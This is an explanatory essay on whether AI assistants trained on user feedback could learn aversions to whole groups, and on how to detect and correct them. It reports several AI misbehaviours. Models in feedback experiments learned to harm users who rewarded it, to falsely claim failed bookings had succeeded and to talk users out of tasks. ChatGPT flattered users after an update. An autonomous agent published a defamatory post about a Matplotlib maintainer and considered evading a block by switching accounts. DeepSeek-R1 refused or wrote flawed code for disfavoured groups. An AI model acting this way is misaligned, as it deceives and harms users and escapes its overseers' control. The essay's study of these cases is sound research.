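Two attempts to prevent the harm had limited success. In the first, GPT-4o-mini removed harmful conversations from the training data. This reduced the harm in some settings, but in the therapy setting the model still became worse, even though the filter eventually rejected almost every conversation. The post suggests that the model extrapolated from the replies that passed the filter, among which slightly worse ones had received higher ratings. A filter that catches only outright refusals might therefore not stop an assistant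 from learning to withdraw if slightly shorter answers keep getting better ratings.

The second attempt mixed general safety examples into the training data. The harmful behaviour in the therapy setting hardly changed, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. The sycophancy and toxicity scores improved, which would have made the model look safer than it was.

### From exploiting users to avoiding them

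The 2% experiment shows that feedback can teach a model to treat a small minority differently. But the model learned to exploit these users by giving them what they rewarded, whereas a grudge would require it to give them less. Three other results from the same study are closer to a grudge.

In one follow-up, the two kinds of user differed only in their favourite colour. Profiles of users who rewarded harm included details such as a lucky red armband, and the other profiles included details such as a blue stress ball. The model learned to give harmful replies to people who liked red, and did so faster than when the profiles described gullibility. An arbitrary marker can therefore control how a model treats someone. But half of the users in this test rewarded harm, including everyone who liked red, so the test can't show how the model would treat people who liked red but didn't reward harm.

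In another version, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how the conversation continued. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded them. It also did so in 20% of conversations with users who did not, because the two kinds of user initially looked the same. Polite dialect speakers would be in a similar position if hostile speakers of the dialect also began politely. Here, too, half of the users rewarded harm, and Williams and colleagues expect the figures to depend on that share.

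In the third result, users asked an assistant to book a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event, but the booking tool always failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to hide them, mostly by claiming that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers added a filter that caught these lies, the model more often talked users out of booking, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. It had learned to avoid a task that led to bad ratings, but it did this with all users because the tool failed for all of them.

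These experiments show the main components of a group-level aversion: models treated users differently based on a marker, harmed people who merely looked similar, and withdrew from interactions that earned low ratings. That these behaviors would combine into an aversion is an inference, and all the evidence comes from simulated users and small models from 2024. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful when every user rewarded harm, so the basic problem is not limited to one model.

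### How companies use ratings

In the best-documented case from a real product, the model shifted towards pleasing users. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it flatter people, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), also cited too much focus on short-term feedback.

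OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, arguing afterwards that using thumbs-up data at all is risky.

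The episode makes it more plausible that user ratings can change a popular assistant's manner in ways its maker doesn't notice. It is weaker evidence about hostile users, because OpenAI changed several things at once and its account doesn't describe any group of users receiving worse service.

The account also says that OpenAI combines user ratings with other rewards, such as those for correct, helpful and safe answers, which the examples above leave out. Suppose these other rewards score a full answer 1 point above a refusal, and user ratings have a weight of 0.1. A hostile customer who rates the refusal 1 point higher would reduce the full answer's advantage only from 1 to 0.9, so the assistant would still learn to answer fully. The other rewards offer less protection if the company gives user ratings more weight, or if the model that judges helpfulness is worse at recognising good answers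 in the dialect.

According to an unconfirmed story, GPT "stopped speaking Croatian" because Croatian users had downvoted too many of its replies. *Lost in Translation*, by the translation company Ciklopea, repeats this as a popular story and gives no source. The story is consistent with the policy gradient only if the users rated replies in Croatian lower than replies in another language. If they had downvoted everything equally, training would not have pushed the model to switch languages.

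Companies can also use feedback as a warning instead of a reward. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to study people's responses in order to detect and diagnose faults in a model's behavior. In such a system, an angry customer could prompt someone to review the conversation, and the reviewer might discover that a network outage caused the anger.

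### Learning from what users write next

Most people never press a thumb, but many write a second message. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn that message into a training signal without any rating. Their method shows the model the user's follow-up and recalculates how probable each token of its earlier reply would have been if it had known what the user would say. The signal for a token is

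A = log [ π(token | conversation, follow-up) / π(token | conversation) ].

Training makes the token more probable if A is positive and less probable if A is negative. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no, the model adds an explanation, and the user complains. The model assigns the extra words a lower probability when the complaint is in its context, so training discourages them.

The method can learn quickly. In one test, a 4-billion-parameter model adapted after each exchange with a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries. An automated judge preferred its summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200. When the researchers reversed the user's taste after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed its style.

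Fifty interactions are much closer to a few than the thousands in Williams and colleagues' rounds. But all 50 came from one user with a consistent taste, and the test measured how well the model served that user, not whether it also behaved differently toward similar people.

The effect of abuse on this method's training depends on how the model reacts to abuse within a conversation. An insult unrelated to the reply might leave the token probabilities unchanged. Kleine Buening and colleagues found signals close to zero when the next message was unrelated to the reply. But suppose that seeing the insult in advance would make the model more guarded, lowering the probability of the word that opens a detailed explanation from 60% to 30%. Then A = log(0.3 / 0.6), or −0.69, and training discourages the explanation. The weights now carry a reaction that would otherwise have ended with the conversation.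 Uniform hostility doesn't cancel out as a constant reward would, because the signal pushes the model towards what it would have written if it had known that the abuse was coming.

Training may again miss polite customers, because someone who gets a full answer and leaves satisfied sends no follow-up for the method to learn from. In their main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues started with about 20,000 real conversations. These were about 3% of a larger collection, selected because users had expressed some reaction, such as dissatisfaction or a request for a correction. The researchers then dropped some 6,000 that had no follow-up. Training on the rest improved an 8-billion-parameter model on all the main tests. Training on a random sample of conversations also produced some gains, though smaller, so a company doesn't have to train mainly on complaints.

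The quick reversal in the summary test suggests that friendly follow-ups could undo an aversion quickly. But the method alone does not distinguish well-meant signals from hostile ones, as Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that developers could add principles for interpreting feedback to the model's prompt.

### Do millions of other ratings protect a group?

Hillel and colleagues found that one user's ratings can change a model's responses to all users, although in their main tests that user supplied a tenth of the training examples. Their finding challenges the common argument that a few hostile ratings can't matter because a large company pools so many.

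In their post, Williams and colleagues argue that the number of examples probably matters more than their share of the training data. They point out that a language model can talk about Paris without 5% of its training data being about Paris. This fits the evidence on rare training examples, where unrelated text did little to weaken what a model had learned about a rare marker.

In policy-gradient training, other ratings dilute the hostile ones only if they push the same weights in the opposite direction, as ratings from polite dialect speakers would. If the company trains on every rating once, each hostile rating moves the weights about as far whether the pool contains a thousand other ratings or a million. For a group whose marker is easy to recognise, the hostile share *within the group* therefore matters more than the hostile share among all users. The share among all users matters when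 the model can't tell the groups apart, but then it can't learn an aversion to one of them.

Dilution works better if the company trains on a random sample. If it draws 10,000 ratings from a million, the sample has a 3% chance of including any of three particular ratings. But companies may prefer informative examples to random ones. Suppose the phone company copied Williams and colleagues' procedure and used the worst-rated sixteenth of its conversations as thumbs-down examples. If the 5% of customers who are hostile always leave the lowest ratings, they would supply 80% of those examples.

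Williams and colleagues don't state how many users made up the 2% in their experiment, which makes it harder to judge how few are enough. Most of their runs used 160 new starting situations per environment in each round. If the therapy setting counted as 12 to 24 environments, 2% comes to roughly 40 to 80 users a round. Only an eighth of all conversations received a thumbs rating, so perhaps 5 to 10 of these users gave one in each round, if the procedure selected them as often as everyone else. These are estimates, and the 2% run may have used different settings. Over many rounds, the total would still be far more than three people, and all of them rewarded the same behaviour.

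Ratings from three abusive customers would be much less consistent. One might give a low rating because the answer was long, another because it was slow, and a third because of the contract's price. The parts of their ratings that don't depend on the reply would tend to cancel out, and the rest would push the model in different directions. A few hostile users are therefore most dangerous when they all give low ratings to the same kind of reply, the company reuses their conversations, and few polite members of their group leave ratings. Limiting each user's influence would help if one person had left all three ratings, but not if three people had.

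None of the studies discussed here trained a model on ratings from hostile members of a group and then measured how it treated polite members of the same group. Researchers could adapt Williams and colleagues' colour test to do this. A tenth of the users who like red would rate full answers lower than refusals, while all other users, including everyone who likes blue, would reward good help. After training, the researchers would compare the answers given to polite users in the two groups. They could then repeat the test with only three hostile users, and with hostile users who give every reply the same low rating.

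## Have systems in real use shown anything like a grudge?

Nobody has run that colour experiment with hostile users, but systems in public use have met hostile people, so a group-level aversion could have formed by accident. No documented case shows one. In three well-known incidents, a system insulted or attacked people after it or another system had a bad encounter. In a fourth case, the DeepSeek-R1 model treated groups unequally, but the cause was probably different.

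| Case | Acquired from the system's own bad encounters? | Extended to harmless people who resembled the hostile ones? | Harsher than the evidence supports? | Outlasted the encounter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay (2016) | Partly, by copying abusers | No sign of it | Yes | Unknown |
| Chatbots on Kevin Roose (2023–24) | No, from published text | No, one person | Probably | Yes |
| Matplotlib agent (2026) | Probably | No sign of it | Yes | Briefly |
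| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | No sign of it | Affected whole groups, but not because of hostile members | Yes | Yes |

### Tay copied its abusers

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a teenage girl on Twitter and two messaging apps. Its profile read "the more you talk the smarter Tay gets", according to the Eticas Foundation. Tay was soon posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

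In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft apologised and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. Statt noted in *Microsoft apologizes for 'offensive and hurtful tweets' from its AI bot* that the company did not explain the vulnerability in detail. A spokesperson said only that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills". Reports at the time found that many of the worst posts were sentences users had told Tay to repeat.

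A program that repeats a sentence on command hasn't necessarily learned anything. Tay would have learned from its abusers only if it later used their phrases with other people, and Microsoft has not published the records that would show how often this happened.

Tay's attackers fed it abuse about Jews, women and other groups, and Tay posted abuse about those groups. A grudge would instead have made Tay ruder to people who resembled its attackers, and no report describes this. Such people would include anyone who used the slang of 4chan, the message board where many people believe the attack began.

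Tay did criticise one group, Gamergate, which ran an online harassment campaign against women in the video game industry. It told several users, in almost the same words, that "Gamer Gate sux" and that all genders are equal. But the repeated wording suggests that someone had prepared the answer in advance. The technology site Gizmodo wrote that Tay seemed "hard-wired" to reject Gamergate, and some users accused Microsoft of editing the tweets.

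Copying could still produce something that looks like a grudge. Suppose the phone company trains its assistant to imitate whole transcripts, including what the customers wrote. The three abusive customers all wrote in dialect, so the assistant could learn to associate that dialect with insults. It might then become ruder to polite dialect speakers than to anyone else.

### What chatbots wrote about Kevin Roose

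In February 2023, New York Times columnist Kevin Roose talked for two hours with the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. The chatbot called itself Sydney and tried to break up his marriage, as Roose recalls in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*. His report on the conversation became famous, and Microsoft soon restricted the chatbot.

For months afterwards, readers sent Roose screenshots in which other chatbots seemed hostile to him. One user asked a version of Llama 3, which Meta released more than a year after Sydney, "How do you feel about Kevin Roose these days?" It replied with several bitter paragraphs that ended with "I hate Kevin Roose."

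In a 2024 article, *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?*, Roose suggested that chatbots had absorbed the coverage of Sydney through their training data or web searches. He thought they had learned to associate his name with the downfall of a prominent chatbot, and so saw him "as a threat".

Published text is a plausible source of the hostility, because Llama 3 had no connection with Bing and took no part in the conversation with Roose. Some people who had liked Sydney blamed Roose for its restrictions, and a model that imitates text from the internet can repeat their complaints without representing him as a danger to itself. The evidence therefore doesn't show that the chatbots saw him as a threat.

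It is also hard to tell how common the hostility was. Readers had a reason to send Roose strange answers but not bland ones, so the answers he collected were not a representative sample. The question to Llama 3 also assumed that the model had feelings about him. A fair test would have asked the same question many times about Roose and about other journalists who had criticised AI products.

The answers were apparently easy to change. Roose added text to his website, invisible to human visitors, asking chatbots to describe him favourably. Within days, several chatbots described him more warmly, although he could not be certain the hidden text was the reason. Companies rarely retrain a model that fast, so if the text did work, it probably worked through web searches. A hostile association in a model's weights would survive such an edit and could reappear whenever the model answered without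 searching. It is unclear whether current models still describe Roose with hostility.

This hostility meets the test of lasting better than Tay's did, because it appeared in models from different companies over more than a year. But it concerned one man, and Llama 3 learned it from text about another company's chatbot. Models could learn hostility toward a group in the same way. If newspapers reported that dialect speakers had abused the phone company's assistant, and developers later trained other models on those articles, those models could link the dialect with abuse before interacting with anyone who speaks it.

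### An agent attacks a software maintainer

The incident that most resembles a grudge involved Matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change that cut the time for one operation from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires that a human understand any new code. He had also set this easy task aside for newcomers.

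In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reports that the agent then searched through his past contributions and looked for personal information about him. It published a post that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy and presented invented details as facts. It also linked to the post under the rejected proposal, as Willison (2026), an independent software developer, confirmed in his own account. The agent later apologised.

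The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model work on someone's computer for long periods with little supervision. Its anonymous operator came forward after six days and said he had not ordered the attack or read the post before it appeared. He had told the agent to blog about its work, and when it reported comments from maintainers, he usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew criticism, he told it to "act more professional".

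Nobody can fully check this account because the operator has not published complete logs. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. One reason is the agent's public activity on GitHub, where the project keeps its code. Shambaugh found that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack about 8 hours in. This pattern is good evidence of an automated system, but the operator could still have sent it a message at any point.

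### What the agent remembered

According to the operator, he switched between models from several companies, so a lasting memory of Shambaugh is unlikely to have been stored in any one model's weights. The agent could have kept a record of the rejection in its current conversation or in its files. The Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that OpenClaw inserts a set of plain-text files into the prompt each time the agent starts work. The agent can edit these files, so a sentence it writes after one encounter can influence the next.

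One of the files, SOUL.md, describes the agent's personality. The copy the operator published describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes an instruction not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it. It lacks the advice in OpenClaw's default version to be careful with anything public and to ask before acting externally when in doubt.

The operator did not know when the line "Don't stand down" was added to the file, and the timing bears on whether the agent had a grudge. If he wrote it before the agent had met any maintainers, the agent may have been following a general instruction about conflict. If the agent added it after earlier rejections, bad encounters had already changed how it treated people. The agent could also have picked up the attitude on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that it had used. Only the file's editing history could show which of these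 happened, and the operator has not released one.

### Did it turn against other maintainers?

Soon after the attack, the agent listed lessons in Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026). One was that "some contributors will block AI submissions regardless of technical merit", and another was to "fight back". These lessons generalize from Shambaugh to a kind of person, and the agent could have reread them before its next dispute. But the claim about "some contributors" was true, since Matplotlib's policy did exclude unsupervised agents. In the same post, the agent also considered appealing to Matplotlib's other maintainers, which would make little sense if it had treated them all as opponents.

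Something close to a natural experiment happened the next day. A maintainer of PySCF, a chemistry program, warned colleagues that the account belonged to an AI agent and suggested blocking it. The agent did not attack this maintainer. It asked its operator what to do and raised the possibility of resubmitting the code from a different account (Rathbun, *Morning Later*, 2026), which would have been evasive but not hostile.

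Meanwhile, the agent kept working with other projects. A maintainer of AiiDA, another scientific program, closed one of the agent's proposals as a duplicate and offered co-author credit. The agent recorded this without complaint. It also continued to answer requests from the mathematics project SymPy. Shambaugh knows of no other attacks.

This is evidence against a general aversion to maintainers, but the agent may have shown restraint because it was instructed to. The operator's instruction to be more professional could have come before the PySCF warning, and in a later comment the agent mentioned guidance not to waste effort arguing with maintainers. Distinguishing a narrow reaction from a suppressed general one would require running copies of the agent with and without the Matplotlib rejection in their files, then giving both the same dispute with a new maintainer.

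Matplotlib's own policy was the clearest rule about a group in this incident. The project introduced it after coding agents helped people submit large amounts of poor work, and applied it to an agent whose code Shambaugh had not assessed. The agent called this prejudice, but checking code takes volunteers' time, and a beginner benefits more from practice on an easy task than an agent that may soon disappear does, however good the agent's code is. Shambaugh adds that the maintainers later concluded that the speed gain in this case was too fragile to be worth having.

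### Worse code for disfavoured groups

A system can treat a group unequally without having had bad encounters with its members, as with inherited dialect prejudice. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike reports tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied only the description of who the code was for. It ran each task five times with each of 121 descriptions, for a total of 30,250 requests.

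In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws in 19% of cases when the request named no particular user, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. It also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned, while Western models almost always wrote the code. In some of these cases, DeepSeek-R1 planned the program in detail before replying with a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the model without any outside filter, so the behavior must have been in its weights.

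The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than the refusals. Each description produced 250 answers. If the descriptions made no difference and the answers were independent, at least one of the 121 descriptions would still have about a 10% chance of reaching 27.2% by luck. Another language model graded the code. It agreed with a human on 91% of a sample of 85 answers, but that sample is too small to show whether it graded code for Tibetans more harshly. Still, CrowdStrike found significantly worse code for several politically sensitive groups, and luck cannot explain a refusal rate of 45%.

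Some caution about a group can be reasonable. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that DeepSeek refused 61% of requests on behalf of the Islamic State, which few people would object to. But when it did write code for the group, 42.1% of the code was flawed, compared with about 23% for ordinary requests in the same round of tests. The person asking can see a refusal, but a hidden flaw could go unnoticed and expose other people's data.

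CrowdStrike does not know the cause and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately taught the model to write bad code. It suggests that training to meet China's political rules gave the model negative associations with certain names, which then spread to programming, as in emergent misalignment. Nothing suggests that Tibetan or Uyghur users had abused the model or given it bad ratings. The treatment meets three of the four tests for a grudge because it affects people who did nothing, goes beyond any evidence about them and persists across conversations. It fails the remaining test, that the model learned the behavior from bad interactions, though comparing finished answers cannot check this.

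An aversion like the phone company's would probably be harder to notice than any of these cases. Tay and the Matplotlib agent attracted attention because they published insults, and Roose could recognise his own name. A dialect speaker who receives a short answer doesn't see the longer one that somebody else got. CrowdStrike found its differences only by sending thousands of matched requests, which could not show how the differences arose. The lack of a documented group-level aversion is therefore only weak evidence that no system in use has one.

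## How could such an aversion be detected and corrected?

Matched requests like CrowdStrike's can reveal that a system treats two groups differently. To find out whether hostile users caused the difference, researchers would have to control which users the system interacts with, and nobody seems to have published an experiment that does this. Such an experiment would need no new methods, and a first version could use a small open model.

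### An experiment with invented groups

The researchers first invent two towns, say Orrimond and Telvane, each with its own spellings of a dozen common words. No training text describes the towns' inhabitants, so the model starts with no learned bias for or against them. Before any training, the researchers send it the same polite requests in both towns' spellings and in standard English, and record how often it refuses.

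They then simulate a few months of customer service. In each run, 0, 1, 3, 10 or 50 customers from one town abuse the assistant and rate full answers below refusals. An equal number of neutral customers from the other town ask the same questions and rate the answers on their merits. This second group helps separate the effect of the hostile customers from the effect of exposure to unfamiliar spellings. The towns swap roles in half of the runs, in case the model responds better to one set of spellings. The rest of the data consists of several thousand ordinary conversations in standard English.

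Next, the researchers update the model. Training on ratings, imitating transcripts and sharing a file of notes could each give a different result, so each method needs its own runs. Afterwards, new and uniformly polite customers write from both towns and from neither. If R is the share of a town's polite requests that the model refuses, then

acquired aversion = (R hostile town − R neutral town) after − (R hostile town − R neutral town) before.

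If refusals rise equally for both towns, the model is reacting to odd spelling rather than to either town. If they rise for standard English as well, it has become more likely to refuse customers in general. The runs without hostile customers show how large a gap in refusal rates can arise by chance.

The image experiments never included examples that contradicted the false rule, so a further series of runs would add 27 or 297 friendly customers to the hostile town for every three hostile ones. In another series, the hostile customers would rate every reply equally low, which should do little harm on average if the policy-gradient argument is right.

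To see whether the aversion lasts, the researchers continue training on ordinary conversations and repeat the measurement after every thousand. The aversion may fade very slowly if none of those conversations contains the hostile town's spellings. The researchers could then add conversations with polite customers from that town and count how many it takes to eliminate the gap.

### How many conversations the test needs

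Suppose the model normally refuses 5% of polite requests, and the hostile customers raise this to 10% for their town. The number of conversations needed in each arm of a simple comparison is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ is 5%, p₂ is 10% and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real increase of this size (80% power). The result is about 435 conversations per arm. Detecting a rise from 5% to 7% would take about 2,200 per arm.

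The 435 conversations per arm are a minimum. The formula for acquired aversion subtracts one difference from another, which adds noise, so it needs about 730 conversations in each of its four parts. Training results also depend on chance, such as the order of the examples, and 435 conversations with one trained model can't show how another copy would have turned out. If differences between training runs account for 2% of the variation in refusals, the researchers would need about 600 conversations per arm, with 20 from each of 30 runs. Thirty runs are affordable with a small model but very expensive with a large one.

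### What single-question tests miss

A standard bias test asks a fresh model one question at a time. If the model refuses one group 5% of the time and another 10%, a single question from each group would produce the same outcome 86% of the time. Asking thousands of questions would reveal the difference, but only if some of them contain the group marker, and none did in the sycophancy and toxicity tests that Williams and colleagues ran. A fresh conversation also lacks the earlier rounds in which the hiring models formed their preferences, and it may not load the memory file where an assistant keeps its notes.

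The phone company would therefore need its own test before each update. It could take several hundred polite requests, rewrite them in the dialects its customers use, and compare how the old and new versions of the system answer them. The rewriting has to preserve the tone, since an extra swear word in the dialect version would spoil the comparison. The company can't test every marker, but it could start with those that have recently appeared in an unusual number of bad conversations, since those are the most likely to cause trouble.

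Besides refusals, the company should compare how often the assistant hands customers to a colleague, ends a conversation or leaves out a step, because training may suppress one of these behaviors and encourage another.

### A minimum rate of exploration

Some remedies change the system's behavior directly and can work even if nobody has found the aversion. One is a minimum rate of exploration, which guarantees that every group sometimes gets the treatment the system would otherwise withhold. For example, the company could require full answers for a random 10% of dialect speakers, whatever the assistant predicts about them.

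Correction at that rate is slow. After three hostile conversations, the company estimates that 17% of conversations in the dialect will be hostile. If the true rate is 5%, the estimate takes about 90 more conversations to fall to 7.5%. If the system learns only from customers who get full answers, about 900 dialect speakers have to write in to supply those conversations, and about 800 of them get curt replies.

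The evidence that broader contact helps comes mainly from people. In Toma City, their false impressions were smaller when they met all the groups equally often. The bonus for variety worked far better on language models than appeals to fairness or a higher temperature did, so a rule outside the model should decide when to explore.

Exploration can cost a lender the whole loan. A full answer costs the phone company almost nothing, so the company has little reason to stop at 10%. It could forbid the assistant to vary its effort by group.

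### Correcting for how the data were collected

Even with full answers for everyone, the ratings may come from an unrepresentative few. *Inverse-propensity weighting* corrects for this by giving more weight to observations that were less likely to reach the company:

estimated average = (1/N) × Σ (outcome / probability of observing it).

N is the number of all customers, and the sum covers those whose outcome the company observed.

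In the earlier example of 30 dialect speakers, the 3 hostile customers outweighed the 27 polite ones by 3 to 2.7 because only one in 20 polite customers left a rating. If each polite rating is weighted to count 20 times, the average push towards full answers rises from 2.7 to 54.

The weakness is that individual results can fall far from the average of 54. There is a 25% chance that none of the 27 polite customers leaves a rating, and then the company has no ratings from them to multiply. If two of them do, it has three ratings with a weight of 1 and two with a weight of 20. A common measure of how much information weighted data contain is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each rating. Here it gives 2.3, so the five ratings contain about as much information as two or three equally weighted ones.

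The company also has to know how likely each customer is to leave a rating. That depends partly on satisfaction, and the company can't see how satisfied the silent customers were. Chats with and without feedback can differ in other ways too. In one large collection of chats, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that the prompts that led to feedback, positive or negative, tended to be less specific than others.

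These problems largely disappear when the company sets the probabilities itself. If staff review a random 2% of all conversations, each reviewed conversation stands for 50. The filter that Ensign and colleagues added to the patrol forecasts relied on the same principle, since the rate at which the system sent officers to each district was known. Random review does take staff time, and it gives noisier estimates for small groups.

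### Training for the worst-served group

Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a small group barely affects it. Suppose dialect speakers supply 1% of the data and the model's error is 0.60 for them and 0.10 for everyone else. Halving the dialect error lowers the average by only 0.003, which is about what the model would gain by improving from 0.100 to 0.097 for the majority. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, replaces the average with the error of whichever group does worst:

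minimise, over the model's weights, the largest value of L(g) among all groups g,

where L(g) is the average error for group g. In practice, the algorithm keeps a second set of numbers that says how much each group counts, and raises the number for any group whose error is high. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) describes a version for training on human preferences, by Ramesh and colleagues, that also adjusts for group size so that small groups don't lose out.

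According to the same paper's summary of work by Sagawa and colleagues, group DRO greatly improves accuracy for the worst-off group and lowers average accuracy only slightly. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applied the method to a language model learning mathematics. In the hardest group, the share of problems solved at the first attempt rose from 33.9% to 37.7% with a simple version of the method and to 39.6% with an improved one. The result shows that the method can work in this type of training, but the groups were kinds of problem, so it remains unclear whether the method would protect groups of people.

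The simple version also concentrated on about 12 groups, while the improved one, which smoothed its error estimates, focused on about 24. Noise in the estimates is a likely reason. The problem would be severe for a company with a thousand small groups, because the group that looks worst on a given day has often just been unlucky.

Group DRO could even backfire with hostile users. If the company measures error by customers' ratings, and the only dialect speakers who leave ratings prefer refusals, the dialect will look like the worst-served group. The algorithm will then give extra weight to the ratings that teach the assistant to refuse. To avoid this, the company has to measure the quality of its answers to polite requests another way, such as with independent reviewers.

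*TPO* (2026) partly does this by also allowing for errors in the preferences themselves. It modifies direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies by widening the margin between the preferred reply and the other. The standard method keeps pushing that margin up without limit, much as the simple model of hostile conversations approached certainty. The robust version removes this pressure, so a few consistent but unrepresentative judgements should do less damage, though they would still push the model in the wrong direction.

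All of these methods are difficult in practice because somebody has to name the groups in advance. Weight decay and input noise protect less precisely, but they don't require anyone to know which dialect will be affected next.

### Limits on each user's influence

Alternatively, the company could limit each customer's influence on the model. It could count only one rating per customer in each training round, or cap the total weight change that one customer's conversations can cause. Suppose one angry dialect speaker leaves 30 ratings and 27 polite ones leave one each. The angry customer accounts for 53% of the group's ratings, but under 4% if only one rating per customer counts.

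Hilel and colleagues found that pooling doesn't reliably dilute one person's feedback, which is a good reason for such a cap. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) adds a theoretical reason by proving a bound on the error of a model that predicts human preferences. The bound depends on both the number of people who gave feedback and the number of examples. A rule about other people is therefore better based on 30 ratings from 30 people than on 30 ratings from one person.

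A cap doesn't help when three different abusers share a dialect. In that case, the company could require that a marker appear among a minimum number of distinct customers, perhaps 50, before it can affect training. Until then, the company would have to mask or drop the marker, and this is easy to do for a place name but hard for a dialect that affects every sentence.

Another possible approach is the reward-features method, which describes each person's preferences as a mixture of general features, such as brevity or warmth, and can estimate a new person's mixture from a few examples. An angry customer's ratings would then mostly change the estimate of what that customer wants. But the general features are learned from everyone's data, so those ratings would still have some effect on other people.

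Limiting each user's influence discards useful feedback from committed users and requires the company to recognise people across conversations. Anyone can also get around the limits by opening more accounts.

### Memories that record conduct and expire

The safest design for an assistant that keeps notes is to have it record what a particular person did, when, and how often, instead of a verdict on a group. A note such as "This customer threatened staff on 3 March" affects only that customer.

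Designers can't assume that a learner will automatically keep its judgments of individuals separate from its judgments of groups. *Stereotypes as Bayesian Inferences* models people as judging both at the same time, and finds that when information is limited, impressions of a group can form faster than impressions of its members, because the group's record pools everyone's behaviour. A customer-service assistant has similarly limited information about most people, since it deals with them only once or twice.

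A system can let an aversion fade by giving incidents less weight as they age. Suppose the weight of each incident halves every 30 days. Under the company's usual prior, a customer whose only three conversations were hostile has an estimated risk of 17% at first. After 90 days, the three incidents together count as 0.375 of an incident, and the estimate falls to 1.375 / 20.375, or under 7%. It keeps moving towards the 5% base rate even if the customer has no further conversations.

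Personal records can still reproduce a bias against a group. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026), which tests ways of adapting a model to each user's sensitivity to toxic language, warns that user profiles may reflect a classifier's bias as much as the user. The earlier detector raises false alarms twice as often in dialect, so after ten harmless messages, 40% of standard English speakers and 65% of dialect speakers would have at least one false alarm on their record. Recording the actual words and having a person check them before they affect anything would prevent most of this.

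A company whose notes expire quickly will be unprepared for people who return every few months to threaten its staff. Expiry also affects only the memory file, so if developers train a model on the notes before they expire, the association can survive in the model's weights.

### Ending the conversation and nothing more

The narrowest response to abuse is to end the encounter and carry nothing forward. In August 2025, Anthropic let its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models do this in rare and extreme cases, as a last resort after several refusals. Jackson (2025), in *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations and Protect ‘Model Welfare’*, reports that the models do not use this ability when someone may be at risk. In The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, a reporter tried to provoke the model into ending a conversation, but it kept chatting.

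In October 2026, Anthropic added a rule against "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* reports that ordinary frustration, pushback and testing are exempt. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, adds that ending the conversation remains the main way to enforce the rule, and that the rule does not mention bans. Caswell (2026), in *Claude is cracking down on abusive users*, cites research that found one in three Americans swear at chatbots, so the exemption for frustration affects many people, and an assistant that ended the conversation at the first swear word would do so very often.

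Anthropic introduced the feature partly out of concern for Claude's possible welfare, and no study has tested whether it prevents group-level aversion. It might, because abuse that affects only the conversation in which it occurs would not change how Claude treats the next speaker of the same dialect. Similarly, under Anthropic's published guidance, if a user reveals an intention to hurt someone, Claude may be more wary for the rest of that interaction.

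Even if an assistant starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, a hostile conversation can still affect later ones if the company trains on it. The company should therefore keep hostile transcripts out of routine training, or at least balance them with polite conversations in the same dialect. It should also check which customers' conversations the assistant ends, because an assistant that misreads a dialect as aggressive would end more conversations with people who speak it.

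### Do counterexamples undo a false impression?

Showing the learner friendly members of the group might correct an aversion that has already formed, but people often explain such members away. A person who dislikes a group can put a likeable member in a special category within it, which psychologists call *subgrouping*, or treat that member as not really belonging to it, which they call *subtyping*. Subtyping leaves the person's opinion of the group unchanged.

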